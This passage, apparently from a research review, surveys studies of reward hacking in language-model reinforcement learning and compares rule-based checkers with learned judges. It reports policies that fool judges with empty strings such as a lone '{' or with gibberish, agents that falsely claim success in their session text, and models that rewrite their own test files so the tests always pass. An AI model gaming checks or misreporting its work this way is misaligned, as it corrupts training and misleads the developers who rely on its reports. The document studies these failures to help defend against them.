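These curves average over many flaws and do not identify which one training will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict that flaw before training began. Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, solved maths problems, and a learned judge decided whether each answer matched the correct one.

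Such judges sometimes accept answers with no content, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". A policy can learn this trick only if it happens to produce the string and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a measure called *exposure*:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × the judge's false-positive rate for it.

Training used 256 answers per step. Suppose 1.2% of them consist of a lone "{", and the judge accepts that string on 63% of problems, as one of the tested judges did. Then about two such answers earn a reward at each step (256 × 0.012 × 0.63 = 1.94). This number, the pattern's exposure, is just above 1.92, the lowest exposure of any pattern that a policy exploited in the main runs. If only 0.3% of the answers were a lone "{", the exposure would be 0.48.

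Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 sampled answers fitted any of the 14 patterns in the study, so Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns. They fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples with each pattern. They combined these percentages differently in three versions of the policy, so the same pattern could be rare in one version and common in another while the judge stayed the same.

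Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, they first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest judge false-positive rate in 6 of those runs, and it was the one the policy produced most often in 2.

Six further runs, each with only two planted patterns, tested the product more directly. In one run, the policy claimed in 2.13% of its answers that an advanced algorithm had confirmed the result, and the judge accepted the claim 61% of the time. In 0.59% of answers, the policy wrote a vague explanation of why the answer was correct, which the judge accepted 90% of the time. The first pattern had an exposure of 3.33 and the second 1.35, and the policy exploited the first despite its lower false-positive rate. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in all six runs.

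Doubling the exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. The fitted line puts the start near step 140 for an exposure of 1.94 and near step 70 for an exposure of 4, although exploitation began sooner than predicted in the runs with two planted patterns.

Exposure predicts only the first pattern to spread. In six runs, a second pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most answers in a group use the same pattern, it no longer scores above the group's average, but a pattern that the judge accepts more reliably still does.

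### What planting the patterns leaves open

In the main runs, planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect in real data. In the runs with two patterns, the share was 3% to 3.8%. Lyu and colleagues point to a separate experiment in which hacking examples made up 1% of the training data and the behaviour resurfaced during reinforcement learning, so even small amounts of contaminated data could matter.

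Without planting, exposure was below 0.03 rewarded examples per step, even assuming the judge accepted every string containing the pattern, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. In the main runs, each policy collected at least 234 rewarded examples of a pattern before exploitation began. At 0.03 per step, collecting that many would take about 8,000 steps, unless training made the pattern more common.

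The study therefore shows which of several available flaws a policy will exploit first, but not how often an ordinary policy would start producing such patterns or whether a more capable one would find flaws outside the 14 kinds.

### Hard prompts make a hack more valuable

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy solved in one or two of eight attempts. It occurred in none of the 12 runs on easy problems, even though one pattern had an exposure of 9.4.

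This is largely because the runs used GRPO, which scores each answer relative to its group. On hard problems, the easily fooled judges accepted only 19% to 23% of all answers, so an accepted hack scored well above its group's average and received a training score of +1.7 to +2.0. On easy problems, they accepted 61% to 67%, and an accepted hack received only +0.7 to +0.8.

The average effect of a pattern also includes the times when the judge rejects it. A lone "{" that the judge accepts 63% of the time does much better than an ordinary answer to a hard problem but about the same as an ordinary answer to an easy one, so on easy problems its rewards and penalties nearly cancel out. Difficulty may not explain the whole difference, because the two sets of problems came partly from different collections.

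A judge that looks safe in a trial on easy problems may fail on harder ones. This creates an awkward choice for developers, because a model has the most to learn from hard problems.

### Whether exposure applies to written rules

The same product applies when the judge is a set of hand-written tests instead of a trained model. The Fibonacci tests from the first section checked only the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that returns only the three expected values passes every time, so the false-positive rate for such functions is 1, and the exposure equals the number of them the policy writes per step.

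In one check, Lyu and colleagues used a judge that resembles a flawed written rule because it accepted every answer outside the required box. The policy began exploiting it at step 150, after about 300 accepted examples, which is similar to the numbers for the real judges. They also cite work on coding tasks with deliberate loopholes, where the model's initial tendency to hack and how hard it was to earn the reward honestly both influenced when hacking emerged.

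The product of a trick's false-positive rate and the policy's tendency to try it should therefore apply to both fixed rules and learned judges, but the two factors would behave differently. A fixed rule always scores the same answer to the same problem the same way, so a trick's false-positive rate is just the share of problems on which it works. If the trick works on all of them, only the policy's tendency to try it matters. With a learned judge, small changes in wording can change the false-positive rate, and the policy can try many variants.

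A written rule is also easier to patch, but patching one flaw may not help much. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a simple filter that rejected one pattern. In two runs, the filter blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different pattern, starting only 10 or 20 steps later than it had without the filter.

### Empty strings and plausible mistakes

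The strings in that study are stray symbols, opening phrases, or statements to the judge that the answer is correct, and none contain any mathematics. A developer can filter them out once someone has noticed them.

Plausible mistakes are harder to remove. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. One accepted solution is correct until the last step, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31. Of 220 wrongly accepted solutions Wang examined, 127 set up the problem incorrectly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity.

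Much of the difference probably comes from whether the judge has the correct answer. A judge that has it can reject a fluent solution that ends in the wrong number, so the remaining flaws tend to involve odd strings. A judge without it has to solve the problem or check every step, and may miss a confidently stated error that no simple filter would catch.

### What a stronger judge buys

Wang paired two policies with judges of different sizes and families. The table gives the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of the test problems before training. Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

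| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Within each family, the larger judge accepted a smaller share of wrong answers by the end and did less damage. But even the best judge still accepted almost half of them, and the policy solved no more problems than before training. The larger policy barely improved either. Unlike the curves that Gao and colleagues found, these results show no clear initial period in which the learned reward helped.

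To check whether the judge was responsible, Wang trained both policies with a reward based on the correct answers. The larger policy then gained 5.4 percentage points and the smaller one gained 2.2. The smaller gain could be chance, so that policy's lack of progress may be due to the short training.

The speed of hacking is less settled than its depth. One theory is that a policy takes longer to hack its judge when the judge is more capable relative to the policy. But in two comparisons Wang chose in advance, the policy with the larger disadvantage fooled its judge sooner, in one case 3.5 times as quickly. This contradicts the theory, though 12 pairs of policy and judge are too few to separate the effect of the capability gap from the effect of the judge's quality.

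All but one of these judges were at least as large as the policy, and the exception was about as good at the problems as the policy. We can therefore conclude little from these results about judges that are clearly weaker than the model they supervise, a situation developers may face with very capable models. Wang cites an August 2026 study of such judges, in which weakening the judge further made hacking faster.

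A judge's size and ordinary accuracy also don't reliably predict its robustness. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, a specialised judge with only 0.5 billion parameters accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. A general model from 2026 with 35 billion parameters rejected almost all of the strings but accepted a lone "{" on 85% of problems. Another judge distinguished right from wrong answers 97.9% of the time, and the model it was built from did so 93.3% of the time. Policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. Huang and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier comparison of maths checkers.

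### Rubrics combine a fixed list with a learned judge

For open-ended questions, developers often give the judge a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and an answer meets the first and last, the reward is 7/10. The list is fixed, like a written rule, but a language model judges whether each item is met, and either the list or the model's judgment can fail.

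Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two kinds of failure. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and had a panel of three more capable models check the results. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

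| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical: new credit rejected by the panel | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science: new credit rejected by the panel | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Medical: change in overall quality | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Science: change in overall quality | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The last two rows come from judges who compared the trained model with the original on a seven-point scale, without seeing the rubric.

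Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. The share was much higher among newly credited criteria, because training favours answers that the judge scores too generously. An error rate measured on ordinary answers can therefore greatly understate the judge's errors during training.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted points that were on topic but not the ones required.

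On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with criteria written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

### Gaps in the rubric itself

A stronger judge cannot correct a rubric that omits something important. After medical training with the stronger judge, a panel of models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it.

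The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. The rubrics encouraged this because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9% depended on whether a statement was true or on leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a different balance of criteria. They also ran each set-up only once. The panel consists of language models, which may share preferences that doctors or scientists would not have.

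The study also suggests a way to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the model's prompt, had the model write answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write them without the rubric. A smaller difference means that the model has learned more of the rubric's criteria. Under the weak judge, this measure stopped improving at around the same time as the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising. The measure doesn't require an outside judge, but because it tracks progress towards the rubric, it could miss damage caused by gaps in the rubric.

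### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different way to limit optimisation. They argue that hacks often lie on sharp peaks, where a tiny change in an answer greatly changes its score. If two nearly identical answers are similar in true quality but receive very different scores, at least one score must be wrong.

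*Gradient regularisation* steers training away from such peaks. The gradient is the direction in which a change to the model's parameters would raise the reward fastest, and its length measures how steep the reward is. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared length from the reward. To estimate the effect of this penalty, it calculates the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it and calculates the gradient again. Each update takes more than twice as long as a result, but updates took up only a small part of the total training time in the experiments.

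Ackermann and colleagues compared it with a KL penalty on GSM8K. The learned judge had 1.5 billion parameters and was given the correct answer. The figures are percentages of test problems solved.

| Reward and policy size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Written rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
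| Learned judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Learned judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without regularisation, the policies learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Gradient regularisation prevented much of the damage, but policies trained with the learned judge still performed worse than those trained with the written rule and no regularisation. GSM8K favours the written rule because every problem has a numerical answer that a program can check.

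The KL penalty was much more useful here than the results of Gao and colleagues might suggest. This may be partly because the runs without it continued long after accuracy had peaked. Stopping at the peak might have worked as well, but a developer without the correct answers would not know when accuracy had peaked.

A variant of the KL penalty can do better than stopping early. Ackermann and colleagues measured divergence from a copy of the model that they regularly updated during training, instead of always from the original model. In a summarising task with a gold model, this raised one model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no strength of the ordinary penalty matched it. Another model did not improve, scoring 82.5% with the ordinary penalty and 82.0% with the variant.

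Gradient regularisation could also steer the policy towards an error if the judge is wrong over a wide range of similar answers, because small changes to those answers would not affect the score. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this happen, but their judge had access to the correct answer and the hacks involved unusual formatting. The plausible mistakes in Wang's experiments might be a harder case, because a judge that misses a faulty step could accept it in many different wordings.

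## Rule-based checkers and learned judges compared in training language models and computer agents

On GSM8K, a rule-based checker trained better models than a learned judge did, but the answers to these school word problems are numbers that a program can easily compare. In harder mathematics, software and everyday computer use, a correct result can take many forms. A rule written for only one form makes mistakes that a judge might avoid, so researchers have trained the same models with each signal. Both signals in these runs score the whole attempt after it is finished, so timing and horizon stay the same. The effect of the score's source is harder to isolate because many of the runs combine a rule with a judge instead of replacing one with the other.

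### Correct answers that a rule rejects

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. The reference verdicts came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which closely matched two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers. More than 99% of the answers a checker accepted were correct.

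The checkers also rejected correct answers. The headline average is 14%, which matches the rate for the simplest of the three checkers, one that mostly compares strings. The two that can parse formulas rejected 7% to 8% of correct answers. One rejected answer was 45°, where the stored answer was π/4. Another was n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, where the stored answer used the symbol for "n choose 4".

These misses become more common as the problems get harder. The string-based checker missed 22% of correct answers on the most difficult mathematics collection, and all three checkers missed more than 40% on a collection of general science questions. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

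GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so a wrong rejection changes the scores of the whole group. Suppose two of four answers to a problem are correct and the checker accepts both. Each gets a score of +1, and the wrong answers get −1. If the checker rejects one of the correct answers because of its format, the other gets +1.7 and the rejected one gets −0.6, the same as the wrong answers. If it rejects both, all four get 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

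### Adding a judge to the rule

Huang and colleagues used a two-stage check to try to recover correct answers that the rule had rejected. The rule checks each answer first, and a learned judge, which is given the correct answer, checks only those the rule rejects. The judge can therefore only add to the answers the rule accepts.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several versions of this check. The mathematics rows below give the average percentage of problems solved across six tests, and the science row gives the percentage solved on one test.

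| Training problems | Before training | Rule only | Rule + untrained judge | Rule + General-verifier | Rule + the team's fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | – | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | – | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The untrained judge, an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a prompt, raised the average on DeepScaleR by 2.3 points and lengthened training by about a quarter. The rule in these runs was one of the better ones and missed only about 6% of correct answers in the DeepScaleR test, so even a modest number of wrong rejections seems to make training less effective.

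Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same judge on about 20,000 examples of sound verdicts. Among answers that the rule had rejected, the judge now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. Although the judge had improved on both measures, it worked less well as a reward. After about 450 training steps on DeepScaleR, the policy learned to get answers accepted by writing only a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. The training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The table understates this decline because it reports the best saved version from each run, not the last one.

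Fine-tuning does not always have this result. General-verifier, a judge fine-tuned by another team, did better than the rule alone on all three collections.

The untrained judge could also be fooled. Huang and colleagues gave each judge 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. The untrained judge accepted empty symbols less often than the fine-tuned one (24% compared with 30%) but accepted gibberish more often (21% compared with 11%). Training with the untrained judge probably stayed free of reward hacking because the policy rarely produced such strings, as the exposure measure in the previous section would predict.

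### Judges that give a verdict without reasoning first

All of those judges write out their reasoning before deciding. Another team trained xVerify, a family of judges that give the verdict directly. These judges accepted the main kinds of worthless answer at most about 1% of the time. Huang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter version in the two-stage check for 550 steps, and the policy did not hack it. The training reward never differed from GPT-4o's assessment by more than 0.004. The policy solved 21.7% of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 20.4% for the policy trained with the untrained judge.

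A judge that gives a direct verdict may be harder to mislead than one that reasons in writing first, for two reasons. A phrase such as "I know the answer is correct" can steer written reasoning, which a direct verdict doesn't involve. Training on a plain choice between right and wrong may also teach a judge to ignore wording unrelated to correctness.

The evidence for either reason is weak, because only one training run used xVerify, and xVerify differs from the hacked judge in size and training data as well as in how it answers. A better test would train two judges from the same base model on the same examples, one to answer directly and the other to answer in the hacked judge's format. Still, the result gives developers who have to choose a judge now a reason to try one that answers directly.

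### A learned score on top of software tests

For software, the usual hand-written rule is a set of tests. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that reads a coding agent's entire session and its proposed fix, without running any code, and outputs the probability that the fix works. They used the judge to train an agent with 30 billion parameters and tested the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The agent solved 51.8% of the issues when trained with tests alone as the reward, and 54.8%, or 15 more issues, when trained with both tests and the judge.

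The learned score supplemented the tests in that comparison and did not replace them. If s is the judge's score, between 0 and 1, the reward was:

- 1 + s if the fix passed the tests
- s if the agent finished but the fix failed
- s − 0.5 if the agent did not finish.

A failing fix can earn at most 1 and a passing fix earns at least 1, so a failing fix can never outscore a passing one, however highly the judge scores it. The judge's score matters most when all 16 attempts at an issue get the same test result. The agent would learn nothing from tests alone in that case, because every attempt would get the same reward, but the judge's score still distinguishes the attempts.

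Shum and colleagues also trained agents on the judge's score alone, in place of the rule-based checker's. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained this way improved quickly at first but did less well later in training. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
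| Tests and judge | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Judge only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| A poorly calibrated judge only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The good judge did about as well as the tests, and combining the two did best everywhere. But the judge is not independent of the tests, because it learned from them. Shum and colleagues collected over 400,000 sessions, kept about 100,000, and labelled each one by running the tests on the result. A large, varied training set can average out mistakes that differ from task to task, but if the tests consistently accept a certain kind of bad fix, the judge will learn to accept it too. The researchers also removed tasks that no attempt had solved, since overly strict tests are often the reason.

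### Two judges that pick winners equally well

Researchers often evaluate a judge by having it choose the best of several attempts. Shum and colleagues compared two early judges whose choices raised the share of issues solved by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they used these judges as rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

To choose a winner correctly, a judge only needs to give the top score to a good attempt. Suppose it gives three successful attempts 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and two failed ones 0.7 and 0.4. It picks a successful attempt as the winner, but the average score is 0.5, so training relative to that average would make two of the successful attempts less likely and one of the failed attempts more likely.

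Across all the attempts, the better judge's chance of scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure was 0.095 higher, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1. It was also about three times as well calibrated, meaning that its scores came closer to the actual success rates. Ranking, calibration and the judges' training data all changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Ranking is the more likely cause, because adding a constant to every score or doubling them all would spoil the calibration but leave group-relative rewards unchanged.

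Shum and colleagues attribute the collapse to unreliable rewards but do not identify a particular exploit, so the collapse may not have been reward hacking. Either way, a developer who had checked only how well the judges picked winners would have had no warning.

### Replacing the rules for computer use

Some agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Rule-based checkers for these tasks usually inspect the machine afterwards, for example by reading a saved file. Each application needs its own checker, and an update to the application or a change to a website can break the checker.

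In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a learned judge instead of such rules. Their judge summarizes each step of a session in a few lines of text, then picks the screenshots that might settle the question and examines them one at a time. They found that an existing judge became less accurate when it read many screenshots at once, even if the decisive one was always among them.

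They trained two models on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, in three groups: the Chrome browser, the Impress presentation program and the operating system. Each group had 12 to 24 training tasks and a similar number of unseen test tasks. The alternatives were OSWorld's rules and two earlier judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. The table gives percentages, with success determined by OSWorld's rules in every row.

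| Reward | Unseen tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Unseen tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B | Training tasks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 22.9 | 30.2 | 51.4 |
| SeekJudge | 28.0 | 31.6 | 43.9 |
| CUAJudge | 24.5 | 25.1 | 41.6 |
| OS-Themis | 22.5 | 25.6 | 30.2 |

Averaged over both models, agents trained with SeekJudge scored 3.3 points higher on unseen tasks than agents trained on the rules, with a standard error of 1.15. The agents trained on the rules scored about 7.5 points higher on the training tasks, so they carried less of what they learned over to new tasks. Since the rules also scored the tests, any bias in the scoring should have favoured the agents trained on them.

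That standard error covers the variation between repeated runs on the same 58 test tasks, so the result could differ more on another set of tasks. The advantage was about 5 points for one model and 1.5 for the other. CUAJudge raised the first model's score slightly and lowered the second's by 5 points, while OS-Themis barely changed the first's score and lowered the second's by about 4.5 points. Replacing a rule with a judge therefore doesn't always improve results.

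SeekJudge may succeed in part because it gives partial credit, both for the whole session and for individual steps, while the rules give only a pass or a fail. Wan and colleagues tested this with one model on the Impress tasks. The model scored 30.4% on unseen tasks when trained with the rules and 38.8% when trained with the full SeekJudge reward. It still scored 35.9% when SeekJudge gave only a pass or a fail, so partial credit doesn't seem to explain the whole gain.

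The learned reward also depended on the rules it replaced. SeekJudge rates a session on several scales, and a small model converts these ratings into one score. Wan and colleagues fitted that model to about 1,000 sessions that OSWorld's rules had labelled. With a version fitted to other benchmarks, the Impress result was 36.5%, still higher than with the rules. They ran this check for only one model and one group of tasks.

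### How much of the judges' reward the rules confirmed

In the runs with Qwen3-VL-8B, Wan and colleagues scored every training session with both the judge and the rules. If the pass rate rises faster under the judge than under the rules, the agent may be learning to exploit the judge. The table shows the change in pass rates over 75 training steps, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise confirmed by the rules | Unconfirmed rise |
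|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

CUAJudge's figures look like reward hacking. The agent trained with it improved greatly according to CUAJudge's verdicts, but the rules confirmed only a sixth of that improvement, and the agent also did worst on unseen tasks. OS-Themis had the smallest rise in pass rate that the rules did not confirm of the three judges, but it still trained a poor agent. It was too strict, passing fewer sessions than the rules did throughout training.

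A pass that the rules do not confirm may still be correct. Wan and colleagues also ran a capable judge, built on OpenAI's Codex, over about 1,000 sessions from another benchmark, and it disagreed with the rules on 71. A person who did not know which verdicts came from the judge agreed with it on 48 of those. Some of SeekJudge's 4.2 points may therefore reflect good work that the rules missed. The rules' own score is zero by definition, so it cannot reveal any hacking of the rules.

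### What experts make of both

Human labels avoid that circularity. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 sessions of agents using websites, then compared the benchmarks' rules and 12 learned judges with the experts. When the rules accepted a session, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, but the rules accepted only 55.9% of the sessions that the experts considered successful. When the most precise judge, built on GPT-4o, accepted a session, the experts agreed 69.8% of the time, and it accepted 83.1% of the successful sessions.

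At these rates, for every 100 truly successful sessions, the rules would accept 56 of them, plus about 11 failures. The judge would accept 83, plus about 36 failures.

When a rule wrongly rejected a response, it was often because the rule required exact wording. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park, and the rule rejected the reply because it contained more than the words "Acadia National Park".

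These errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, the experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. The rules reversed that order, giving GPT-4o 25.6% and Qwen2.5-VL 29.5%. The GPT-4o judge also put Qwen2.5-VL ahead, and it overstated both agents' success, giving GPT-4o 50.0% and Qwen2.5-VL 52.6%.

### Judges that trust the agent's account

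Several of the GPT-4o judge's mistakes came from the agent's description of its work. In one session, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and marked the session as successful.

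More capable judges make the same kind of error. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 sessions from the web, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people had labelled each session independently, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the human verdict 89.7% of the time. Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and the ratio was still about two to one for the strongest. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as complete.

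Sun and colleagues then changed what the judges could see. Showing them different screenshots moved average accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of verdicts. The text clearly helps judges, so leaving it out is not a good option. But the agent writes that text and can easily claim success when it has failed. If such claims raise the reward, training will make them more frequent whether or not they are true.

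A harder subset of 284 sessions, mostly ones on which the human labellers had disagreed, better indicates how a judge would perform in training. Many of these sessions are failures that look like successes, and training against a lenient judge would push an agent towards producing them. The best judge's accuracy fell to 69.7% on this subset, no better than marking every session a failure. The average judge scored 52%.

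Cost also limits the use of the best judges. One pass over the full set with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or roughly ten cents a session, so judging a million training sessions would cost around $100,000. Cheaper models tended to be more lenient. Qwen3-VL-30B, for instance, correctly labelled 99.8% of the successes but only 46.3% of the failures.

### An agent that can edit its own test

The rules in these comparisons mostly erred by being too strict, but an agent can also hack a written check, most simply by changing it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a small task in which a language model must combine a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The problem and the test are in separate files, and the model can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true objective, which training never uses, is whether the model's expression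 solves the original problem.

Of eight models trained directly with this reward, two learned to cheat and the others got better at the arithmetic. Khalifa and colleagues then gave the models that had not cheated preliminary training on 15,599 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model. About 1.2% of those solutions, or fewer than 200, involved cheating. The researchers had kept every solution that passed its test, a common practice that cannot remove successful cheating.

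After this preparation, two of the larger models cheated on more than 96% of problems by the end of reinforcement learning, and their true performance fell as they cheated more. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

The earlier training also affected how the models cheated. A model that had seen o4-mini's solutions replaced the test with one that always passes, while a model that discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone kept the test and changed the target number to one it could reach.

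The true objective in this experiment is a few lines of code, so a written rule would have worked perfectly if it had checked the answer against a copy of the problem that the model could not edit. The weakness was the model's access to the files. The same remedy applied in the apple-collecting room described earlier, where agents rarely tampered once the feedback was out of reach. It is harder to keep tests out of reach of real coding agents, because they often need to edit tests as part of their work, and some released models have cheated by editing them.

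### A rule that rewards padding

A check may reward the wrong thing even if the agent cannot tamper with it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using automated access rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool in use. A language model had to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. Because there were only 124,416 possible combinations of features, the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered, and so knew the true quality of every explanation.

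The true score combines precision (P), the share of cited features that matter, with recall (R), the share of important features that the explanation cites. It equals 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Suppose three features settle a decision. An explanation that cites exactly those three has P = 1 and R = 1 and scores 1. One that also cites five irrelevant features has P = 3/8 and R = 1 and scores about 0.55. A checker that tests only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision gives both explanations the maximum score.

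Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the exact score and with several flawed versions of it. The model started at 0.73 on the true score. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs.

| Check used as the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Are the cited features enough to settle the decision? | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Does the explanation cite the important features? | 0.69 |
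| Is the decision itself right? | 0.71 |
| Exact score, but misreading each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Exact score for an outdated set of access rules | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Exact score, with a language model reading the explanation | 0.87 |

The two checks that ignored irrelevant features led to padding. In the first "enough features" run, the model's proxy score on new problems ended at 0.94, while its true score fell to 0.67. When the check covered only the decision, the model was almost always right, so in 137 of the 150 training steps every answer earned the same reward and the model learned nothing.

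The language model in the last row, a version of Claude Haiku, did no measurable harm. It only identified which features an explanation cited, and a program calculated the rest of the score. It was also slightly strict on average. This was a single run, and it provides little evidence about judges that decide by themselves whether a whole task is a success.

To compare the flaws, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each checker's *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. The loss in true score, compared with training on the exact score, roughly followed

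loss = β × selection error × share of training steps that taught the model something.

The value of β was 1.81 for checkers that were too generous on average and 0.77 for checkers that were too strict. With a selection error of 0.2 and useful feedback on 60% of steps, the expected loss is about 0.22 for a generous checker and 0.09 for a strict one. Generous errors were therefore about 2.3 times as damaging as strict errors of the same size.

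The researchers repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. Generous checkers again did more damage for the same selection error, but the size of the effect was much less stable. The damage from the "enough features" check was between 0.02 and 0.10 in the new runs, compared with 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The finding that generous checkers do more damage is therefore better supported than the factor of 2.3.

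Software tests can also be too lenient. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an audit in which the tests for 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted an incorrect fix. Wrongly rejected answers may simply be easier to notice in mathematics and web tasks, where the rule compares an answer with one stored form.

### Which errors an agent can exploit

A checker or judge that accepts bad work creates an incentive to hack, because the agent can earn the reward without doing the task. Rejecting good work wastes training but does not reward bad work. For example, an agent that gets no credit for a full sentence about Acadia National Park can learn to reply with only the name. The designers may not have wanted such a terse reply, but the agent still has to find the right park.

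An agent's incentive to exploit a wrong acceptance depends on whether it can cause the error on purpose. It can't reliably exploit acceptances that occur at random, but an edited test file passes every time. A learned judge's mistakes are usually less dependable than that, though an agent can try many wordings. The difference between random and deliberately caused errors may explain an apparent conflict with another study that Arunkumar and colleagues cite, which added random errors to the rewards for GSM8K and found wrong rejections more damaging than wrong acceptances.

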